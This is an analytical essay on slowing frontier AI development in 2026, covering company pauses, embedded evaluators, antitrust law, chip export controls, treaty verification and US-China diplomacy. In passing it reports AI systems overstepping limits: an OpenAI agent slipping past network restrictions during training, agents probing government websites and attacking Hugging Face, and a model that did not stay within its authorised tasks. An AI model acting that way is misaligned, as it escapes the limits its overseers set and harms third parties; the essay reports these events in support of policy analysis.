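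He admits four weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different data, which makes their results hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It also misses improvements made after a model's initial training, including the large gains from teaching models to reason step by step. And because some text is unpredictable, the score has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

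The most serious problem is probably that perplexity misses improvements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity scores, though they are almost three years apart. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 was already 24 points above GPT-4. A limit based only on perplexity would have missed most of that progress, which may be why OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other tests.

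A limit on perplexity would cover gains from using compute more efficiently, which a limit on compute would miss. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration comes from these gains. But other developers haven't published comparable perplexity figures, so developers don't yet have a common scale for setting a limit.

### What the companies stopped

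OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed some of their own work in 2026. Three of the four stops in the table were OpenAI's. Its September post *Path to Astra* gives dates for the August pause, and the Press Trust of India and the Associated Press covered the September pause. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed the report.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic, November |
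|---|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models meant for release; the largest planned run | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use with tools | A public release planned for October | Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, of the next model |
| Trigger | The Hugging Face attack | An agent slipped past network restrictions during training | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment |
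| Length | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run | No end date announced | No new date announced | At least six weeks, until January |
| What continued | Other development, more slowly | Work on less capable models | Work on later versions | Smaller-scale research |
| Outside check | No evaluator with standing access | No evaluator with standing access | No evaluator with standing access | Six METR staff inside the company |

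Accounts differ on what triggered the September pause. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much a developer loses by pausing. OpenAI says its September pause had "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest run, and by November its GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 were the two highest-ranked models. So OpenAI remained a leading developer despite the August pause and the loss of GPT-6.1.

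Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports that he called Anthropic's delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. At the recent rate of progress, six weeks amounts to about 1.6 points on Epoch's index, less than the index's margin of error. The actual loss should be smaller still, because Amodei expects research that continues during the delay to make up for some of it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. These transfers could slow its capabilities work for longer than the delay does. Anthropic may also extend the delay in January, but it describes all these measures as experiments and could end them at any time.

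Meanwhile the competition continued. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, even though Hassabis had endorsed a version of Amodei's proposal. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, at least one of them after Amodei's September essay or only days before it.

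METR estimated the speedup at 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that figure very uncertain. Most of the speedup came before Amodei asked the industry to slow down, so it doesn't make him a hypocrite. But at twice the earlier pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay would have before October 2025, and Anthropic could make it up in another six weeks of faster work.

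OpenAI's pauses followed failures in its own systems, so a careful company might have made them even without rivals. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of deliberate pacing, since no incident forced it. All four stops support Grace's view that competitive pressure is finite, because two companies stayed at the front despite giving up weeks of work or a planned product. But neither company made its restraint conditional on a rival's, and no rival responded with a matching pause. On 30 November OpenAI was still complaining that it made safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

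### How much can evaluators see?

Embedded evaluators could supply some of that knowledge. In the two-player game with invented payoffs, mutual slowing became stable if inspectors caught more than two-thirds of violations in time. To catch violations of a real agreement, evaluators would need to know when a company started a large training run and which models its researchers were using. They would also have to be free to report what they found.

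METR's six people at Anthropic come closest, since the company can't block their reports. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. But according to UA.News, METR is so far the only organisation in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish them.

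Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work. A group of evaluators had published an open letter saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR doesn't accept payment for its work, which makes its assessments more credible.

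Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Banks, which Anthropic uses as a comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners. A small team would still have a good chance of noticing something as large as a hidden pretraining run. It could miss breaches of the 14-day rule much more easily, because researchers use AI models all day and a forbidden experiment can look like a permitted one.

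OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. Apollo Research can speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and if anyone else contacts its team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour at OpenAI, but for now it will examine one large training run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet,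 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

OpenAI's arrangement may reveal whether particular models misbehave, but it wouldn't let anyone verify a pause. The assessors' work is limited to agreed topics and periods, so a company could train another model outside those limits.

METR's November report shows that commercial secrecy can also make outside research harder to check. The report came from an earlier project that allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others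 to go faster".

He may well be right, but then evidence that reassures the public could also speed up the race. Evaluators could avoid this by reading the evidence privately and publishing only their conclusions, as long as rivals trusted them. But companies and evaluators could still disagree about what the evidence shows. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. If a company and its evaluators can disagree about whether it has crossed its own threshold, five rivals would need a much clearer one.

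### Which agreements does the law forbid?

A company can slow down alone without any antitrust problem, but agreeing with its competitors to slow down may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a classic example is competitors agreeing to produce less.

Holland & Knight explains that the legality of the agreement depends largely on how a court classifies it. If its only purpose is to restrict output, it is illegal "per se", meaning that the court won't consider its benefits, and concern for safety would probably be no defence. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" is therefore much riskier than a joint safety project in which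 each company sets its own timetable. This is a problem for Amodei's second step, because the companies need a common timetable if none of them is willing to slow down alone.

| Relatively safe | Closer to the line |
|---|---|
| Sharing information about attacks, weaknesses and incidents | Agreeing on the pace of development |
| Testing models together | Coordinating release dates |
| Joint safety research, with independent timetables | Limiting investment in training |
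| One company slowing down alone | Discussing plans for new capabilities |

Antitrust officials have mostly said that safety work doesn't need an exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", a way for big companies to keep out smaller rivals. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. The department was also considering new guidance, which might reassure the companies but wouldn't bind the courts or stop a private company from suing. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by the summer of 2026.

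Lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, quoted by Clubic, thinks the companies hurt their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together and treated slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the long run and that existing law protects them. But AI companies that agreed on a safety standard might be tempted to make it a maximum, as carmakers did in Europe. The carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about a billion dollars.

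The proposed exemptions differ greatly in scope. Amodei asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a much narrower one, which reportedly became part of the annual defence bill. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, it would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. It wouldn't protect an agreement to slow down.

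OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing safety in September. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said they didn't need a waiver for those talks. The talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety rather than slowing down together. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* adds that the three were planning an industry standards body, and that Altman reportedly told his staff they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead.

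A standards body would face little legal risk in agreeing on how to measure perplexity or run an evaluation. Holland & Knight's analysis suggests that the risk would rise sharply if its members promised not to train beyond a certain score. Amodei's proposed laws would avoid this problem, because each company would be obeying the government and wouldn't need an agreement with its rivals.

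## Can governments control what researchers cannot?

A government can require a licence to train large models, inspect the work, and fine or close a company that breaks the rules. It is also a big customer, so it can refuse to buy from developers that won't accept testing, though this only affects developers that want its contracts. It can deny a data centre planning permission or a connection to the grid. But these powers mostly stop at the border, and the best Chinese models were only six and a half to eight months behind the leader in April 2026. To affect developers abroad, a government has to control something they need to import.

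### A few companies make the chips

The largest training runs use tens of thousands of accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks require. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best chips. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML in the Netherlands makes. Two South Korean companies and one American company make nearly all of the fast memory that accelerators need. If the American, Taiwanese, Dutch and South Korean governments acted together, they could keep new accelerators from reaching almost anyone, but they couldn't recall the millions already in use.

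The United States already restricts chip exports, but it does so to stay ahead of China, not to slow AI down. On 16 November 2026 it announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company is headquartered in the United States. Washington has also loosened its controls at times. It has let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and Trump suggested that sales of the newer Blackwell chips could follow in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

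Restricting chips to hold China back makes it harder to get China's help with a joint limit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. China can also withhold materials. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, according to the Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The controls also give China a strong reason to develop its own chip industry. If it catches up, the other governments will no longer be able to limit the world's chip supply without its consent.

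### How inspectors could check a limit on training

Suppose that governments agreed to limit the compute used to train a model. They could check compliance in four steps:

1. Chipmakers give every accelerator a number and report who buys it. Owners report any later sale, as they do with cars.
2. Inspectors count the chips in each registered data centre. Between visits, a trusted server can send a chip a signal and time the reply. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light.
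3. Developers report every run above a certain size before it starts, including how many chips they will use and for how long.
4. Inspectors compare the reports with what the chips did. For example, a developer could save copies of the model at regular points during training, and inspectors could repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether they get the same result.

If a developer falsified 5% of the stretches, an inspector who repeated 60 chosen at random would catch at least one false one 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). But the inspectors would need access to the developer's code and data, and they might work for a rival state. Saved copies also can't reveal a run on chips that nobody registered.

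In November 2025, the AGI safety non-profit MIRI proposed a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. The table shows how long different clusters would take to complete a run, assuming each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

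| H100 chips | 10^22 operations | 10^24 operations | 5 × 10^26 operations (Grok 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 145 days |

So a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would need five years to reach the banned level. Repeating the Grok 4 run would take an enormous data centre months. With cooling, 100,000 of these chips use about as much electricity as a small city, so inspectors would have little trouble finding them.

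### Smuggling, scattered chips and better methods

Smaller violations are much harder to detect. About 80 chips could complete a run of 10^24 operations in a year, using less power than a large supermarket. Grunewald and Fist, at the Center for a New American Security, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That many H100s in one place could repeat the Grok 4 run in less than four months. Registration would make smuggling harder, since a missing chip would leave a gap in the records, but it would be less useful for chips sold before the register existed.

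A developer could also spread its chips across many buildings. Chips normally have to exchange data constantly during training over very fast connections, so developers put them close together. But researchers at DeepMind showed in 2023 that eight groups of chips could train a language model while communicating 500 times less than usual, without worse results. If such methods work at larger scales, five unmonitored clusters of 16 chips could together complete a banned run in a year. Inspectors would have to look for data traffic, purchases and informants instead of one large building.

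Falling compute requirements are the most serious long-term problem, because they weaken a limit on compute even if nobody breaks it. Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as MIRI's draft would allow. If the compute needed for the same ability falls threefold each year, somebody could legally train an equally capable model after 5.7 years, or after 3.5 years if it falls sixfold. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithmic improvements to eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. A limit on compute therefore only delays development by several years, unless governments keep lowering it or also slow the research that makes training more efficient.

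### What exists in late 2026

No government has such a limit, but the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks once it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations. It must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model and order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

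An executive who expected AGI to be worth trillions might treat a fine of 3% as a cost of doing business. Losing the European market would be worse, but it wouldn't stop a foreign company from building AGI. The company could keep its best model in-house and use it to build the next one.

The White House Accord covers the developers that matter most. All five American companies at or near the frontier signed it in September, as did Nvidia, which sells most of them chips. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

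- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces how it will check that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

These dates make the Accord easier to judge, since anyone can see in February whether the companies have kept to them. But the companies hire their own auditors, and none of the milestones limits what they may train or how fast. The Accord could still help prepare for stricter rules, because a regulator enforcing a limit would need people inside each company who know what it is training, and these teams might include them.

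Foreign governments tried something broader on 9 November, when the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, mostly by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the resulting "Paris call for AI safety and security". Developers promise to disclose the known risks of their advanced models, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a common public database. Governments plan to give whistleblowers confidential channels and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

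France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed, along with ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the talks, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* doesn't list their countries among the signatories. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, and that the French announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

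Of the six states that signed, only the Netherlands controls an essential part of the chip supply chain. The call would have some force if the Dutch made export licences for ASML's machines depend on the promises in it, but it does not commit them to do so.

### Why Washington and Beijing won't slow down

The United States and China could do far more together than the states that signed in Paris. In September their leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on the technology's risks and benefits. But Trump ruled out going further, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the country was leading China "by a lot", by a year or more, and that others wanted to stop its progress for that reason. He added that a leader doesn't open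 its technology to its rival.

Epoch's figures from April suggest a lead about half as large as Trump claims. But a large lead is a poor reason to refuse to slow down. If Trump is right, American developers could spend six months on safety and still be ahead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can be more careful when its lead is bigger. Trump's reason makes sense if he wants to be as far ahead as possible, or if he thinks the dangers are small.

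Beijing has not refused as bluntly. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it asserted that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposed technological monopolies and restrictions that disrupt the supply chain. On that view, a cap on training would look like another way to keep China behind, especially while Washington is restricting its access to chips. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that at the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. They could pursue both aims without slowing development.

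Bessent had set modest goals for the talks, expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, he said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider agreement on safety, but according to The Straits Times, the Chinese account included only a promise of greater cooperation.

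The incident channel is also unfinished. As of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A working channel could still prevent a disaster. Without one, if a swarm of agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese systems, as OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, China might think the attack was deliberate.

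### Does racing serve a state's own aims?

States race to become more secure, but Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would make them less secure. A state might lose the race. The United States could also provoke a more determined effort from China by treating AI as a contest that only one country can win.

The second is war. Governments can't measure AI capabilities as easily as they can count missiles, so two states may both believe they would win a conflict. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may attack first. According to the paper, neither government would probably start a war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, but the danger would rise sharply if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because its political status is already in dispute and it produces a large share of the world's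 advanced chips.

The third danger is losing control of the system. A race takes time and money from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn.

The authors don't think China is racing to superintelligence yet, judging from its public behaviour. They suspect that the American technology industry has helped to exaggerate the threat, as other groups that stood to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. Their judgement about China is the weakest part of their case, since a government that was racing might well hide it. But the risks of war and loss of control would remain even if China were racing, so evidence of a Chinese project would be a reason to negotiate as well as to hurry.

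Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024. He wanted the United States to build up a healthy lead, then give up part of it to work on alignment when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would neither attack before the United States finished nor refuse its terms afterwards. The plan also depends on a government willing to give up some of its lead for safety, and Trump has said he wants to keep the lead.

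### Three designs

People who want states to take charge have proposed very different ways to do it.

| Design | Who must agree | What it would control | What would deter cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty to cap training | At least the United States and China | Whether anyone builds superintelligence, and how fast | Inspections and penalties |
| A single government-run project | One government, or several for an international version | Who builds AGI first, and how | National law at home, and nothing abroad unless other states join |
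| Deterrence | Nobody has to sign anything | Whether one state can get far ahead | The threat of sabotage |

### A treaty to cap training

MIRI's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition that stops the development of superintelligence until it can proceed safely. People could keep using many of today's AI applications. But developers couldn't train another model with as much compute as GPT-4, which took about 20 times what the draft would allow.

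Better methods would gradually make the cap ineffective, which is a stronger objection than the risk of secret data centres. In response, MIRI proposes banning research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. If the ban reduced yearly efficiency growth from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.5, a developer would need about 15 years, instead of 5.7, to reach Grok 4's level within the cap.

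Such a ban would be much harder to enforce than a register of chips, because researchers can work out ideas on paper and much of the banned work would be ordinary computer science. But they usually need large experiments to test whether an idea works in a large model, and the cap would make those experiments harder too. So the treaty might hold for a decade or more. That time would be very valuable if researchers used it to solve alignment, but less so if the ban had caused most of them to leave the field.

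MIRI also concedes that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist, and the events of November support that judgement. But governments have sometimes changed their minds quickly after a disaster, and they could act sooner if a workable draft already existed.

### A single government-run project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A government could merge the leading developers into one project or take over their most advanced work. With the developers no longer competing, a single set of managers could slow down without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake them. Officials could also guard the model weights more closely than a company does.

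The strongest objection is that merging the companies would turn a commercial race into a military one. The race model gives a rough comparison. With the same illustrative settings as before (*μ* = 2 and everyone's capabilities public), the risk of disaster is 45% for five companies with an enmity of 0.5 and 42% for two hostile states with an enmity of 1. The increase in enmity would cancel nearly all the benefit of having fewer teams. If each state knew only its own capability, the risk would fall to 33%, which favors secrecy, but the model leaves out the danger that a state might attack a secret project out of fear of what it could achieve.

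A defender of the project could reply that states will get involved anyway once AGI looks decisive, and that a planned takeover would be safer than a rushed one. That may be true, but it supports having a plan more than starting now. A project shared by several countries would address the objection more directly, because nobody would have to fear a rival's victory. American officials proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946, in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan. Rendall and colleagues think an AI version would face some of the same obstacles. Countries would have to let foreigners into their most valuable laboratories, and would still need inspections to check that no member had a second project at home. Even if the shared project worked, putting so much power in one organisation would be a separate problem.

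### Deterrence between states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) begins with what states would do without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state tried to use superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from a sudden bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

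Deterrence requires a threat that the other side can recognise and believe. A nuclear strike is obvious, but AI improves gradually, and a company may keep its best models to itself for months. An attack on an AI project might come too late to matter, or too early because a spy misread an ordinary training run. The threat may also be hard to believe when both sides have nuclear weapons. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a 2025 critique by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, makes the case against this kind of deterrence.

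Hendrycks and his colleagues propose that states reduce the danger of mistakes by making clear in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. They also suggest building data centres away from cities, so an attack would kill fewer people. Data centres are large, fixed and dependent on outside power, which makes them easy to disrupt, and a saboteur only needs to delay the project. Uncertainty about the limit may even help, because a government that doesn't know exactly where it is has reason to stay well back from it.

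This reply is fairly convincing about data centres but less so about the software inside them, because somebody can copy a model's weights to another site before an attack. As training needs less compute, states will have fewer obvious targets to threaten, so deterrence would weaken for the same reason a cap would. In the meantime, deterrence and a cap could support each other. Inspections would give each state a better way than espionage to find out what the other is doing, and the threat of sabotage would discourage either from expelling the inspectors.

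### What researchers can give governments

Each design depends on technical facts that officials can't establish by themselves. At the meeting on 3 December, the White House and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Only people who understand the mathematics can make such an assessment, and overstating or understating the threat would have serious consequences. Britain and Japan offered the expertise of their government AI institutes at the Paris talks. The signatories also plan to build on the work of an international network for measuring advanced AI.

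Researchers also have to develop the verification tools before a treaty can rely on them. Rival states won't accept a device that only one of them understands. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over suspected tracking and remote shut-off features in its H20 chip. Nvidia said the chip had neither. A chip that reports its location would raise the same suspicion unless Chinese engineers could examine its design. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety, and those forums would be a good place for joint work on verification. Small trials could begin without a treaty. For example, two laboratories could check each other's records of a harmless training run.

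Of the contributions researchers can make, warnings have the least predictable effects. A clear demonstration that AI systems were escaping control could persuade two governments to negotiate, since each would see that a rival's failure could hurt it too. But Szilard's warning about uranium helped start the American bomb project, and evidence that AI systems had begun to improve themselves rapidly could tempt a government to speed up its own work or attack its rival. Researchers who bring such evidence to officials will have more influence if they also bring a limit that both sides could accept and a tested way to check compliance. Researchers also need to define what counts as a serious event for the incident channel.

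## Is trying to steer AGI a distraction from making it safe?

Critics often call trying to steer AGI a distraction, but they mean three different things. Some say it takes people and money from technical safety research, which would help no matter who builds AGI. An engineer who spends a year designing inspections for a treaty, for example, can't spend that year making AI systems safe. Others say that talk of AGI takes attention from harms AI is causing now. A third group says that governments will focus on limiting who may build AI and neglect to prepare society for it. Any of these complaints could be right even if the other two are wrong.

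### Does governance take people from technical research?

A method for making AI systems safer can help whichever company builds AGI first, and researchers can develop it without persuading a government. If the same people could do safety research or work with officials equally well, every hour they spent with officials would be an hour not spent on research.

The available counts are rough. Stephen McAleese estimated in a 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post that about 600 full-time staff worked in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as governance, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical staff doubled while the non-technical staff grew about fivefold. These totals don't show how many of the people who joined governance work would otherwise have become technical researchers.

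The money is even harder to divide between alignment and governance. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, but gives no matching figure for governance. Anthropic spends $336 million on computing about every three days, at the rate Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026.

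Work on making models more capable probably takes far more resources from safety research than governance work does. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. It reportedly broke the promise, and it disbanded the team the next year. With its slowdown in November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic is moving well over 100 engineers into safety and security. That would be a large addition to a field of about 600 people, although many of the engineers will be securing computers rather than studying alignment.

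### Tests are useful only if someone can stop

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that much safety research depends on restraint. It borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. A developer's capability frontier is the most capable system it has built or released so far. Its safety range extends to the most capable system it could build or release safely. Safety research extends the safety range, other AI research advances the frontier, and risk evaluation tracks both. If the frontier is about to pass the safety range, the developer has to hold back. Carlsmith calls the ability to do this "capability restraint".

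A lot of technical safety work is risk evaluation, including tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of progress and audits for hidden goals. A company that can't stop development gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra mattered because the company then withheld the model. Methods for using untrusted models safely also depend on restraint, because most researchers who work on these methods admit that the methods will fail above some level of capability.

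Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of work interact. Suppose that a new system has a 20% chance of being dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, that tests catch half of the dangerous systems, and that developers hold back after one in five failed tests. The remaining risk is 0.20 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or 18%.

| Change | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| Tests catch 70% of dangerous systems | 17.2% |
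| Developers hold back 40% of the time | 16% |
| Both | 14.4% |
| Better alignment methods cut the initial danger to 15% | 13.5% |

Better tests and more restraint together remove 3.6 points of risk, more than the 2.8 points they remove separately, so people who improve the tests and people who persuade companies to comply with them make each other's work more valuable. But the result in the last row doesn't depend on any change in restraint. A new alignment method doesn't require a treaty if developers would adopt it anyway, perhaps because it also makes their products better.

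Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have another argument that does apply to such methods. If racing makes development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the models at each level of capability, so they will have made less progress on safety when the next, more dangerous level arrives. METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing 1.9 times as fast as before, which is close to the doubling in this example, though AI may also be speeding up Anthropic's safety research.

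Supporters of racing argue, as Anthropic did in 2023, that safety research needs frontier models. They conclude that slowing capabilities also slows safety. Stronger models may also do some of the research. This is a good reason to expect slower development to mean less safety progress by a given date, but not by the time models reach a given level of capability. If researchers make *p* units of progress a month with a certain level of model, and developers stay at that level for *m* months, the total progress is *p* × *m*. Slower development increases *m* and needn't reduce *p*, even if the next models would be much better for research.

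The calculation fails if researchers run out of things to learn from the models they have. In that case *p* falls the longer they wait, and most of a long pause is wasted.

### What would researchers do with more time?

Amodei saw little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that year weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He writes that the question then was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and he compares studying those models' alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026, he considered current models a nearly endless source of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when developers don't.

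His change of mind is consistent with the *p* × *m* calculation, because researchers can learn more about deception in a month with a model that deceives people than in a month with one that can't. But he was thinking mainly of experiments, and people could have used extra time in 2023 for other things. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with Aguirre that many dangers would remain even if alignment were solved, and they add another, a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Legislators and diplomats, who work slowly, would have to deal with most of these dangers, and they didn't need better models to begin. Amodei now also mentions time for public deliberation as a benefit of slowing down.

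Anthropic's delay is an example of how a company uses the time. According to UA.News, it has dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, begun training sensitive models on isolated computers, and started replacing outside software with its own. Most of this work protects the models from theft rather than making them better aligned. It is still useful, because anyone who steals a model becomes another competitor without having to train one.

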